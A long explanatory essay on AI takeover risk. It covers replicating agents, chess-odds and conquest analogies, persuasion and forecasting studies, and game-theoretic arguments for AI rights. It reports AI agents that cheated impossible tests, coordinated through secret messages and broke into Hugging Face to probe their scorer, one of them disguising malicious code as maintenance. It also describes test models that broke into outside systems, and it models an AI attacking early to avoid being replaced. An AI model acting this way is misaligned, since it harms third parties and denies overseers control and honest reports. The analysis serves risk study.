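Self-copying software has been circulating since the 1980s. Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in which billions of machines were open to attack and civilisation didn't collapse. He says a new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and they usually catch up long before it infects every computer. He expects feral AIs to end up in the same stalemate.

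The record is good evidence that software can copy itself widely without taking over, but poor evidence about evolution, because most computer viruses hardly evolve. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* notes that the viruses of the 1980s spread between computers but did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich themselves treat viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, since hackers design them and they often don't mutate. Some viruses alter their own code, but this mainly hides them from antivirus software and rarely gives them a new ability. A virus usually fails on a machine its designer didn't plan for, and it keeps failing there until a person writes a better version.

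An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine and try a different approach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm controlled by a language model that can run on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it into an isolated network of varied machines, and it spread without human direction. Individual agents often failed, but many agents kept trying difficult targets until one got in. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. The attempts might all fail for the same reason, but that is much more of a problem for a conventional worm, which repeats one method.

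AI agents also can't spread as easily as computer viruses, which can be tiny and run on almost any computer. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than an hour, whereas a one-megabyte virus would take less than a tenth of a second. In Palisade's tests, the model also needed a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Far fewer computers can run it than can run a virus, and owners of such expensive machines are likely to notice if someone else is using them. This protection will weaken if smaller models become capable enough.

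Defenders can use AI as well, and Boudry's argument relies on tame AIs to hunt the feral ones. The history of computer viruses doesn't show who would win, because until recently neither side had agents that could adapt without a person. That history does make a stalemate a plausible starting point, but an evolving population of agents that lost ground wouldn't have to wait for a human author to change it, as a virus did.

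### When to call an AI evolvable

To measure how evolvable an AI system is, Rana and Singh propose that regulators check for five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways of producing new variants, such as rewriting or merging
- whether something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection
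- whether it can act on the outside world, through a web browser or a cloud account, for instance.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth concerns whether the process could leave the laboratory. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry. A developer could release an agent only if it had passed shutdown tests set in advance and couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke.

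The list is sensible but still lacks the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. Many ordinary agents already have memories, browsers and competitors, so they would meet several of the five conditions while posing little danger. The number of new copies each copy makes would be more informative, and testers could estimate it in a sealed network with realistic defences. They could also measure how often copies differ from their parents in ways that later copies inherit.

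AI companies have moved in the other direction. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version removed that trigger. OpenAI now treats autonomous replication as a subject for research, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

Rana and Singh's rules would also work better for models that a company runs only on its own servers than for models whose weights it has published. The company can log what a model on its servers does and withdraw a faulty variant. Once it has published the weights, it can revoke its signature, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

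## How far greater intelligence turns into control: the evidence

A model that copies itself onto a stranger's computer starts with very little, while people hold the power stations, the armies and nearly all the money. Its chance of taking control depends on how large a disadvantage in resources better thinking can make up for. Nobody has measured this for a takeover, but chess players have measured it quite precisely for chess, and history, persuasion experiments, forecasting contests and security failures give a rougher idea of it elsewhere.

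### Playing without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. Its developers have trained versions of it to start a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in November 2025 against 19 strong players at a chess club. Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money to keep them serious. Leela ran on home computers, played many games at once and took only seconds over its moves. It won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

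Chess ratings put such results on a common scale. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 600 gives 0.97. International masters are rated about 2,400, and grandmasters usually above 2,500. The table gives the rating at which a human would break even with Leela, according to estimates and results its developers have published.

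| What Leela gives up | Time limit | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical (90 minutes + 30 seconds a move) | about 2,600 |
| Rook | Classical | about 2,400 |
| Two knights | Classical | about 2,000 |
| Rook | Blitz (3 minutes + 2 seconds a move) | about 2,900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz (3 minutes + 1 second a move) | about 2,600 |
| Queen | Blitz | nearly 2,400 |

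An ordinary grandmaster with an extra knight and plenty of time is now the underdog against the chess engine Leela. In blitz, even the best players in the world usually lose with an extra rook. Grandmasters from the top 50 won only 9 of 59 such games and lost 39. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players alive, lost a match with an extra rook by 9.5 to 4.5. He had already lost one with an extra knight by 14 to 2, which was a good result compared with those of other top-50 players. They had scored 4 per cent of the points in 80 games with an extra knight, without a win, according to figures from May 2025 that Damas Clásicas quotes on a chess forum.

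*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the public challenge in March 2026 that produced the queen-for-knight result. The organiser offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. At three minutes a side, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so the organiser allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, finally won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

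These results suggest that skill can make up for a lack of material. In Jerusalem, nobody with an extra rook won a game with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with over 90 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated and waited for its opponents to make mistakes. The value of a rook depends on how well its owner can use it, and the same may be true of a police force or a power grid.

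Time matters as much as material. Humans given an extra rook needed a rating nearly 600 points higher to hold their own in blitz than in classical chess. So people would have a much better chance against a takeover that took years than against one that took a day, provided they knew it was happening.

### Where the board misleads

Better play can make up for only so much missing material, and Hoel was surely right that a casual player could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. But machines have overcome larger handicaps than strong players expected. For decades, those players thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game.

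The chess result is hard to apply to the real world for several reasons, one of which is that the humans played alone. The organisers excluded anyone who used a chess program, because an amateur with Stockfish and an extra rook would beat Leela almost every time. If people have AI helpers about as good as the AI they are fighting, and the helpers stay loyal, their extra resources should count for nearly their full value.

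Leela's odds versions had also practised, playing more than a million public games by December 2025 in addition to their training. They do much better without a queen than without two rooks, a comparable handicap, apparently because nobody has trained a version for two missing rooks. If a superhuman chess engine does noticeably worse at chess with an unfamiliar handicap, an AI may do worse still in its first attempt to seize a country. It couldn't rehearse against real governments a million times, though it might learn something from simulations.

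The usual scoring also overstates the machine's success, because a draw earns half a point in chess but a drawn struggle for the world would leave humans in control. If only wins count, Leela "took over" in 18 of its 31 classical games without a rook, or 58 per cent. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would accept one when it was far behind.

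Other differences between chess and a real conflict favor the AI. A chess player can't acquire more pieces, hide them or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. Leela's opponents also knew from the start that they were playing against it. An AI could reduce its handicap by secretly earning money and recruiting helpers before the contest began. So chess shows that a large advantage in skill can overcome a large material disadvantage, but its figures don't apply to a conflict between an AI and humans.

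### Six hundred men and sixteen horses

Conquest is closer to an AI takeover, because it involves deception, allies and incomplete information. In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a Macmillan college history textbook. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred men at most, ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby. Pizarro collected an enormous ransom in gold, but the Spaniards still executed Atahualpa.

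Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses three conquests to argue against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Cortés and Pizarro began with far less power than the empires they defeated. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

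Historians give several causes for the Spanish victories. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* mentions the conquerors' audacity, their guns and horses, and the divisions within both empires. Another cause was smallpox, which swept through Tenochtitlán in 1521, killed thousands and badly weakened the city's army. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says the disease was as important to the city's fall as Cortés's military resources and strategy.

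Smallpox is a serious problem for the analogy, because Cortés didn't plan the epidemic that helped him. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia. That is true, but Afonso conquered much less than Cortés, taking trading ports rather than whole civilisations.

Cortés's local allies are more instructive. Peoples who hated Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, supplied most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlán. The Spaniards only had to persuade them to fight an enemy they already had. Once the city had fallen, Cortés asserted Spanish authority over his allies too. An AI could exploit the same mistake if rival companies or governments each gave it more power to beat the other. Counting only the AI's own resources would then understate its strength, as counting only the 600 men understates Cortés's.

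Luck is harder to judge, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four survived. If 20 such expeditions each had a 10 per cent chance of conquering an empire, the chance that at least two would succeed is about 61 per cent. Two such conquests could therefore easily happen even if each attempt was likely to fail. They support the claim that a much weaker side could win, but are weak evidence that it probably would.

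The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Someone who fears AI can argue that if a small group could conquer people as intelligent as itself, a more intelligent group would find it easier. A sceptic can answer that steel, horses and germs explain much of the Spaniards' success, and that an AI on a rented server has none of them. Both can accept that the Spaniards had knowledge their opponents lacked, because they had fought and deceived other American peoples for decades, whereas Atahualpa had never met an enemy like them.

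### Changing people's minds

An AI without soldiers would need people to act for it, so persuasion is one of the abilities that matter most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AIs with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the main experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win a £1,000 prize.

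The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AIs moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters, or nearly 13 points more than the neutral chat. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising with an AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. They narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AIs' average.

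The researchers then limited an AI to human speed and length. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, not by understanding people better than champions do. A hostile AI would still have this advantage, because nobody will impose a word limit on it. But the result suggests that current models have no secret method of persuasion, and that more speed may not help much once a reader can't take in any more text.

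In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so the effect extends beyond what people say about policy.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations where the user chose the subject. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it, first for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

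The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no vote, though the researchers couldn't rule out no effect on the vote. At the end, another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Lack of opportunity is part of the explanation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent of the target group never came across the topic. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret version had little effect even on them because it could mention the policy only in passing.

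The two experiments are consistent. An AI can change minds when people discuss a subject with it at length, but has trouble when they want to talk about something else. This makes mass manipulation by ordinary chatbots look less dangerous than the June results alone would suggest. The results are less reassuring about an AI that advises a minister or a general, because the adviser's job is to discuss the decisions that an AI seeking power would want to influence. Neither experiment tested that situation.

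They also didn't test whether an AI could persuade someone to commit a serious crime and keep it secret, which is what Lee doubts. Approaching more people helps the AI less than it may seem to, because any of them could report it. If it approaches 100 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to help, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. But if each person also has a 1 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does so is also 63 per cent.

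### Seeing ahead

A planner has to anticipate events as well as influence people, and AIs have quickly become better at forecasting. In September 2026 AIs took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

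A tie with professional forecasters is much less than the advantage Leela has over a grandmaster. It also doesn't show whether the chaos that Barak and Edelman describe soon limits forecasters. If the bots become much better than the professionals over the next year or two, the limit on forecasting accuracy is higher than human experts had reached. If they stay level while improving at everything else, that would be good evidence that the limit is close to where people already are.

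The forecasting contests also leave out most of the skills an AI would need to take control. Someone else chooses the questions, the answers usually arrive within months, and nobody changes their behaviour to defeat the forecaster, as a government would if it suspected an AI of plotting.

### Getting into other people's computers

Some of the evidence about computer security comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and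 had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

These incidents are better evidence of ability than a laboratory exercise in one respect, because nobody had designed the outside systems to be easy. But four incidents can't give a success rate without a count of failed attempts. The models also weren't trying to keep what they had gained, which a takeover would require them to do while the owners fought back.

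Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went much further that month. He feared that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of computers controlled by whoever hijacked them. He did not predict that a swarm would actually do this.

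He gave two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AIs now help to build their successors. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face in July, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that more capable agents, equally willing to do such things, could cause a catastrophe.

The first ground supports expecting stronger models, but does not specifically support the timeframe of 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied within hours that he agreed about slowing down. His reply, as Franzen (2026) quotes it in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, does not mention the internet forecast.

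Security experts disagreed. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thought such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that a swarm could already do many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Both could be right, since a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling anything like the whole internet.

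Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blamed the summer's escapes on very poor security around the tests. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes a security researcher who called the July break-in negligence. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but it has less bearing on what stronger agents could do once out. For the forecast to hold, only one company has to be negligent again.

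### The problem of finding somewhere to run

The most substantial objection is that AI agents, unlike ordinary viruses, need a lot of computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this provides a way of restraining a swarm that has never existed for botnets. A company that owns the swarm's model can cut it off, and even if anyone can download the model, someone still has to provide the computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, similarly told Ortutay that the smartest models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host a runaway copy.

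Thickstun added that he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence in May, but the models that copied themselves were much weaker than the best ones. An escaping AI faces a trade-off, because a model small enough to run in many places is usually not the one that could outwit everybody.

In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried to show in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the trade-off is becoming less severe. They reported that small models could already do many of the separate steps needed to spread across cheap household devices, but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. A larger model completed the whole process in a simplified test, and the researchers estimated that small models would do the same by the end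 of 2026.

The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected to the set-up, pointing out that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility reasonable to consider but said its likelihood was unknown.

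The researchers expect such a population to grow slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one infected device would become a million in about 60 days. Defenders would have weeks to respond, far longer than they usually get with a fast computer worm. But many owners of cheap devices never update them, and there would be no central server to switch off.

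Even a million such devices would run only a weak model, and run it slowly. To take over "the entire internet", that model would have to gain access to data centres and keep that access while their operators tried to remove it. No published test has shown a model doing anything close to this. The forecast is best read as a warning about a possible level of capability, and its date rests mainly on Amodei's judgement.

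### From computers to countries

If the swarm succeeded anyway, the important question would be what "take over" means in practice, as Dhamani asks, because controlling computers gives much more control over some things than others.

In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. This shows how much damage can come through a single supplier, but the company gained no power over its customers, who repaired their machines and carried on. Someone who did this deliberately would do more harm and could repeat it, but would still be far from able to control where an airline flies.

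Amodei's figure of $500 billion in damage helps show how far causing damage is from ruling the world. That would be less than half of one per cent of the more than $100 trillion of goods and services the world produces each year. Wars and pandemics have cost far more, and none has produced a world ruler.

Energy is perhaps the most exposed to attack, since computers manage electricity grids. But engineers can run much of the equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine, and an AI that caused a long blackout would also cut the power to the computers it was running on. Threatening a blackout would serve it better than causing one. The AI would have less control over food. By hijacking computers, it could delay deliveries and cause shortages within days, but it couldn't make farmers plant a crop they didn't want to, or harvest one without workers or suitable machines.

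Armies have protected their most dangerous weapons from this kind of attack. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, points out that launching nuclear weapons almost always takes several people, and that most large companies and financial institutions keep backup records on machines with no connection to any network. Sharp considers the whole discussion absurd and blames AI leaders for years of exaggeration, noting that Amodei and others at OpenAI thought even GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, was too dangerous to release. A poor record is a reason to discount the date of a forecast, but it doesn't show whether hospitals, water companies and small banks are as well protected as nuclear weapons.

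A government's power consists largely of people doing what officials tell them. An AI could forge orders, read private messages and blackmail ministers. Or it could demand obedience in return for restoring essential services, as criminal gangs demand money from hospitals whose computers they lock. A hospital may pay because the ransom is cheaper than the repairs. But a government told to hand over permanent control of its country would be giving up far more, so it would have reason to accept an enormous repair bill, including the cost of disconnecting whole networks.

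So an AI that controlled only computers would be well placed to do harm but not to rule. Its position could improve, though, without any increase in its intelligence. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* can operate any robots or laboratory equipment connected to a computer. Each factory, weapon or office that people connect adds to what an AI could control through computers. When the Spaniards captured Atahualpa in Peru, his 40,000 men didn't save him, and his captors could use his authority over the empire. An army whose drones all took orders from one network would have the same weakness. Requiring several people to confirm each order would remove most of that weakness, but would also make the army slower than an enemy without the requirement.

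## Rivals, deterrence and repeated attempts

An AI that tried to take over an army or a power grid might have to beat other AIs as well as people. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI has a decisive strategic advantage only if it could take control of the world against both kinds of opponent.

How far ahead the leading AI gets depends on its head start and on how fast AIs are improving. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one *h* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then more capable by a factor of

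2^(*h*/*d*)

A leader with a six-month head start is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Bostrom expected improvement to speed up. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the argument, explains that AI would improve faster after a "crossover" point, when the AI itself does much of the work of improving it, as in Good's "intelligence explosion". Bostrom also thought that further improvements would probably become easier to make, and concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely, though a slow one was possible. (The summary's author didn't think the argument worked.)

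Suppose capability takes a year to double the first time, six months the second, three months the third, and so on. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, a rival six months behind has not yet completed its second, and the leader is nearly nine times as capable. But the head start shrinks if the rival can copy or steal the leader's methods instead of making every discovery itself.

Two AIs that want the whole world for different purposes can't both get it. If five equally strong AIs each tried to take everything, each would have at most a 20 per cent chance. They could do better by agreeing to share control, which would still be a takeover from the human point of view.

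### Would one system pull far ahead?

In 2024, the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argued that whoever had superintelligence would completely dominate everyone who didn't. Its example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. A superintelligence might produce decades of military progress quickly. However, the coalition had already built its weapons, and it left the Iraqi government in power.

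Kokotajlo (2019) summarises the opposing view, which holds that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, progress would be continuous and would spread through trade and theft, as in the Industrial Revolution. Other AIs would be only slightly weaker than the leader and could form coalitions against it.

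Boudry expects an arms race that no side finally wins. He thinks a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could respond, which he finds very implausible. But the predators and parasites he compares AIs with can't redesign themselves, so their history is little evidence of how fast an AI could improve.

The best recent argument for a runaway leader is Amodei's, from September 2026, that AIs now help to build their successors. That resembles Bostrom's crossover. But AIs can speed up everyone's research, so this help would give one company a growing lead only if its rivals' AIs were much worse at it.

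Another reason, which Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is that the first AI with roughly human-level abilities might attract so much investment that nobody builds a competitor. This seems less likely, because competitors would also learn from a successful model what is possible and how much money they could make.

### Would other AIs take people's side?

A rival AI could have selfish reasons to defend humans. Suppose life under human control is worth 0.3 to it, and a victory by the leading AI is worth 0. It should then help people stop the leader. But if the leader offered it a share of the world worth 0.5, it might change sides, provided it trusted the leader to keep the bargain after winning. Such trust is risky, as it was for Cortés's allies in Mexico, who came under Spanish rule after helping him defeat the Aztecs.

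Copies of one model may not need such a bargain. The best evidence so far comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

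OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a computer-security test. Each had to break into a particular program in a specified way and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

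The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to break into in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct data for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the data.

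The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments whose results could only help others. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. An agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a newer one, which then assigned work to many others. But coordination sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

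About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. So the agents cooperated with a different model, but one from the same company. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the cooperation.

The incident is discouraging for anyone who expects other AIs to protect people. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but the investigators describe only one that refused outright to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried. However, nobody had asked these agents to guard Hugging Face, and an AI with that job might have behaved differently.

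It did give some evidence that using AIs to watch other AIs is difficult. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule that out.

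Nothing in the incident shows that the agents wanted to control anything for its own sake. METR had an AI classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as having a broader interest in getting passwords or shared computers, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. Gathering passwords and computers to pass a test fits the theory of instrumental convergence, but it is very different from seeking to rule. The agents seldom thought about hiding from people, as opposed to fooling the scorer. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

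Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, Cotra writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. Cotra expects that within about six months, the best agents will be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it and gradually gain control of the company's research. If governments and armies had come to depend on the company's AIs by then, the group might be able to seize power by force.

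In this scenario the AIs capture the company's lead over its rivals, so they don't have to build their own. That makes the scenario more plausible than one where an AI starts from nothing on rented computers. But the six months apply only to the first step. The "50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for how close an incident comes to a takeover. And other companies might be only a few months behind, with AIs that have no reason to obey the hidden group.

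### When an attempt is worth the risk

AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might obey people, an AI about as powerful as people might trade with them, and a much more capable AI might try to take control. Suppose a rational AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and peaceful coexistence at 0.3. It would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of winning was above 30 per cent. If it acted as soon as it passed that point, it would lose about 70 per cent of the time. So even AIs that judged their chances perfectly would often fail, and overconfident ones would fail more often.

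An AI might improve its chance of taking over by waiting, but its developer may replace it first. Suppose its chance of success is 35 per cent now and would be 60 per cent in a year. If being replaced is as bad for it as being defeated, it should wait only if it has more than a 58 per cent chance of lasting the year. Companies that replace their models quickly may therefore provoke early attempts, which are more likely to fail and would show people what to defend against. An AI that expects a rival to win first has the same reason to hurry.

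Whether an AI tries to seize control can also depend on how it expects people to behave. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models humans who can trust an AI or strike first, and an AI that can cooperate or try to seize control. Peace is stable only if the AI would do worse by confronting humans who trust it than by cooperating with them. An AI that expects humans to strike has more reason to confront them, so mutual fear can start a conflict that neither side wants.

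### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that present law makes coexistence worth very little to an AI. The AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the developer. Suppose coexistence would be worth 0.9 to an AI if people left it alone, but there is only a one-in-three chance that they will. Coexistence is then worth 0.3 to it. A law that reliably protected the AI would raise the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt from 30 to 90 per cent.

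Threatening to punish the AI would achieve much less, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a game in which an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

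The AI and people face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

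A law against switching AIs off works only for some payoffs. In one version of the model, an AI that obeys such a law gets 1,500, and the people who exploit it get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. But if attacking a side that doesn't fight back brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division can satisfy both sides. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so together they need more than the 3,999 available. For any such law to work, the AI would also have to believe that people would keep honouring it.

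Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI might give people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future exchanges. To use an invented figure, if trade added 150 a year to the AI's 3,000, its total would reach 5,100 after 14 years of peace, more than the 5,000 from an immediate attack.

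Trade wouldn't make peace certain. If each side expected the other to attack, attacking would still be the best response. But Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights could itself signal that people meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein also assume in their numbers that an AI would gain a lot by attacking unprepared people. But an early AI with few resources might lose even if it attacked first. They acknowledge that people's greater starting resources could change the results, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

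### What rights might not prevent

An AI might keep the peace only until it was strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger. They divide AIs into those that people can reliably control, those that could reliably overpower humanity, and a wide range in between. Rights make a real difference only in the middle range, but an AI there could use its earnings to become stronger. They would therefore forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves or keep secrets from people. These rules are sensible, but enforcing them requires people to notice when a clever AI breaks them.

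Even a powerful AI might gain from trade. If its time was worth £1,000 an hour in research, it would benefit from paying a person £30 an hour to look after its servers, even though it could do the job better itself. But if the person's food and heating used energy that was worth more to the AI than the work, the AI would gain by getting rid of the person. Salib and Goldstein mention this possibility and reply that a powerful AI might instead end the energy shortage, for instance by helping to develop fusion power.

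An agreement could prevent a war and still leave the AI with most of the world's resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side was equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from a war, and people only 8. A deal would still be possible, but people might have to accept little more than 8 per cent.

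Two AIs could make the same calculation about each other. They might prefer sharing the world to fighting over it, and people would be included in the bargain only if they had something to offer or could do enough damage. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes giving an AI legal ownership of its weights and the computers it needs, and argues that the AI would stay loyal afterwards partly because AIs would need the legal system to protect them from one another. That would give them a reason to keep some legal system, though not necessarily one that people control.

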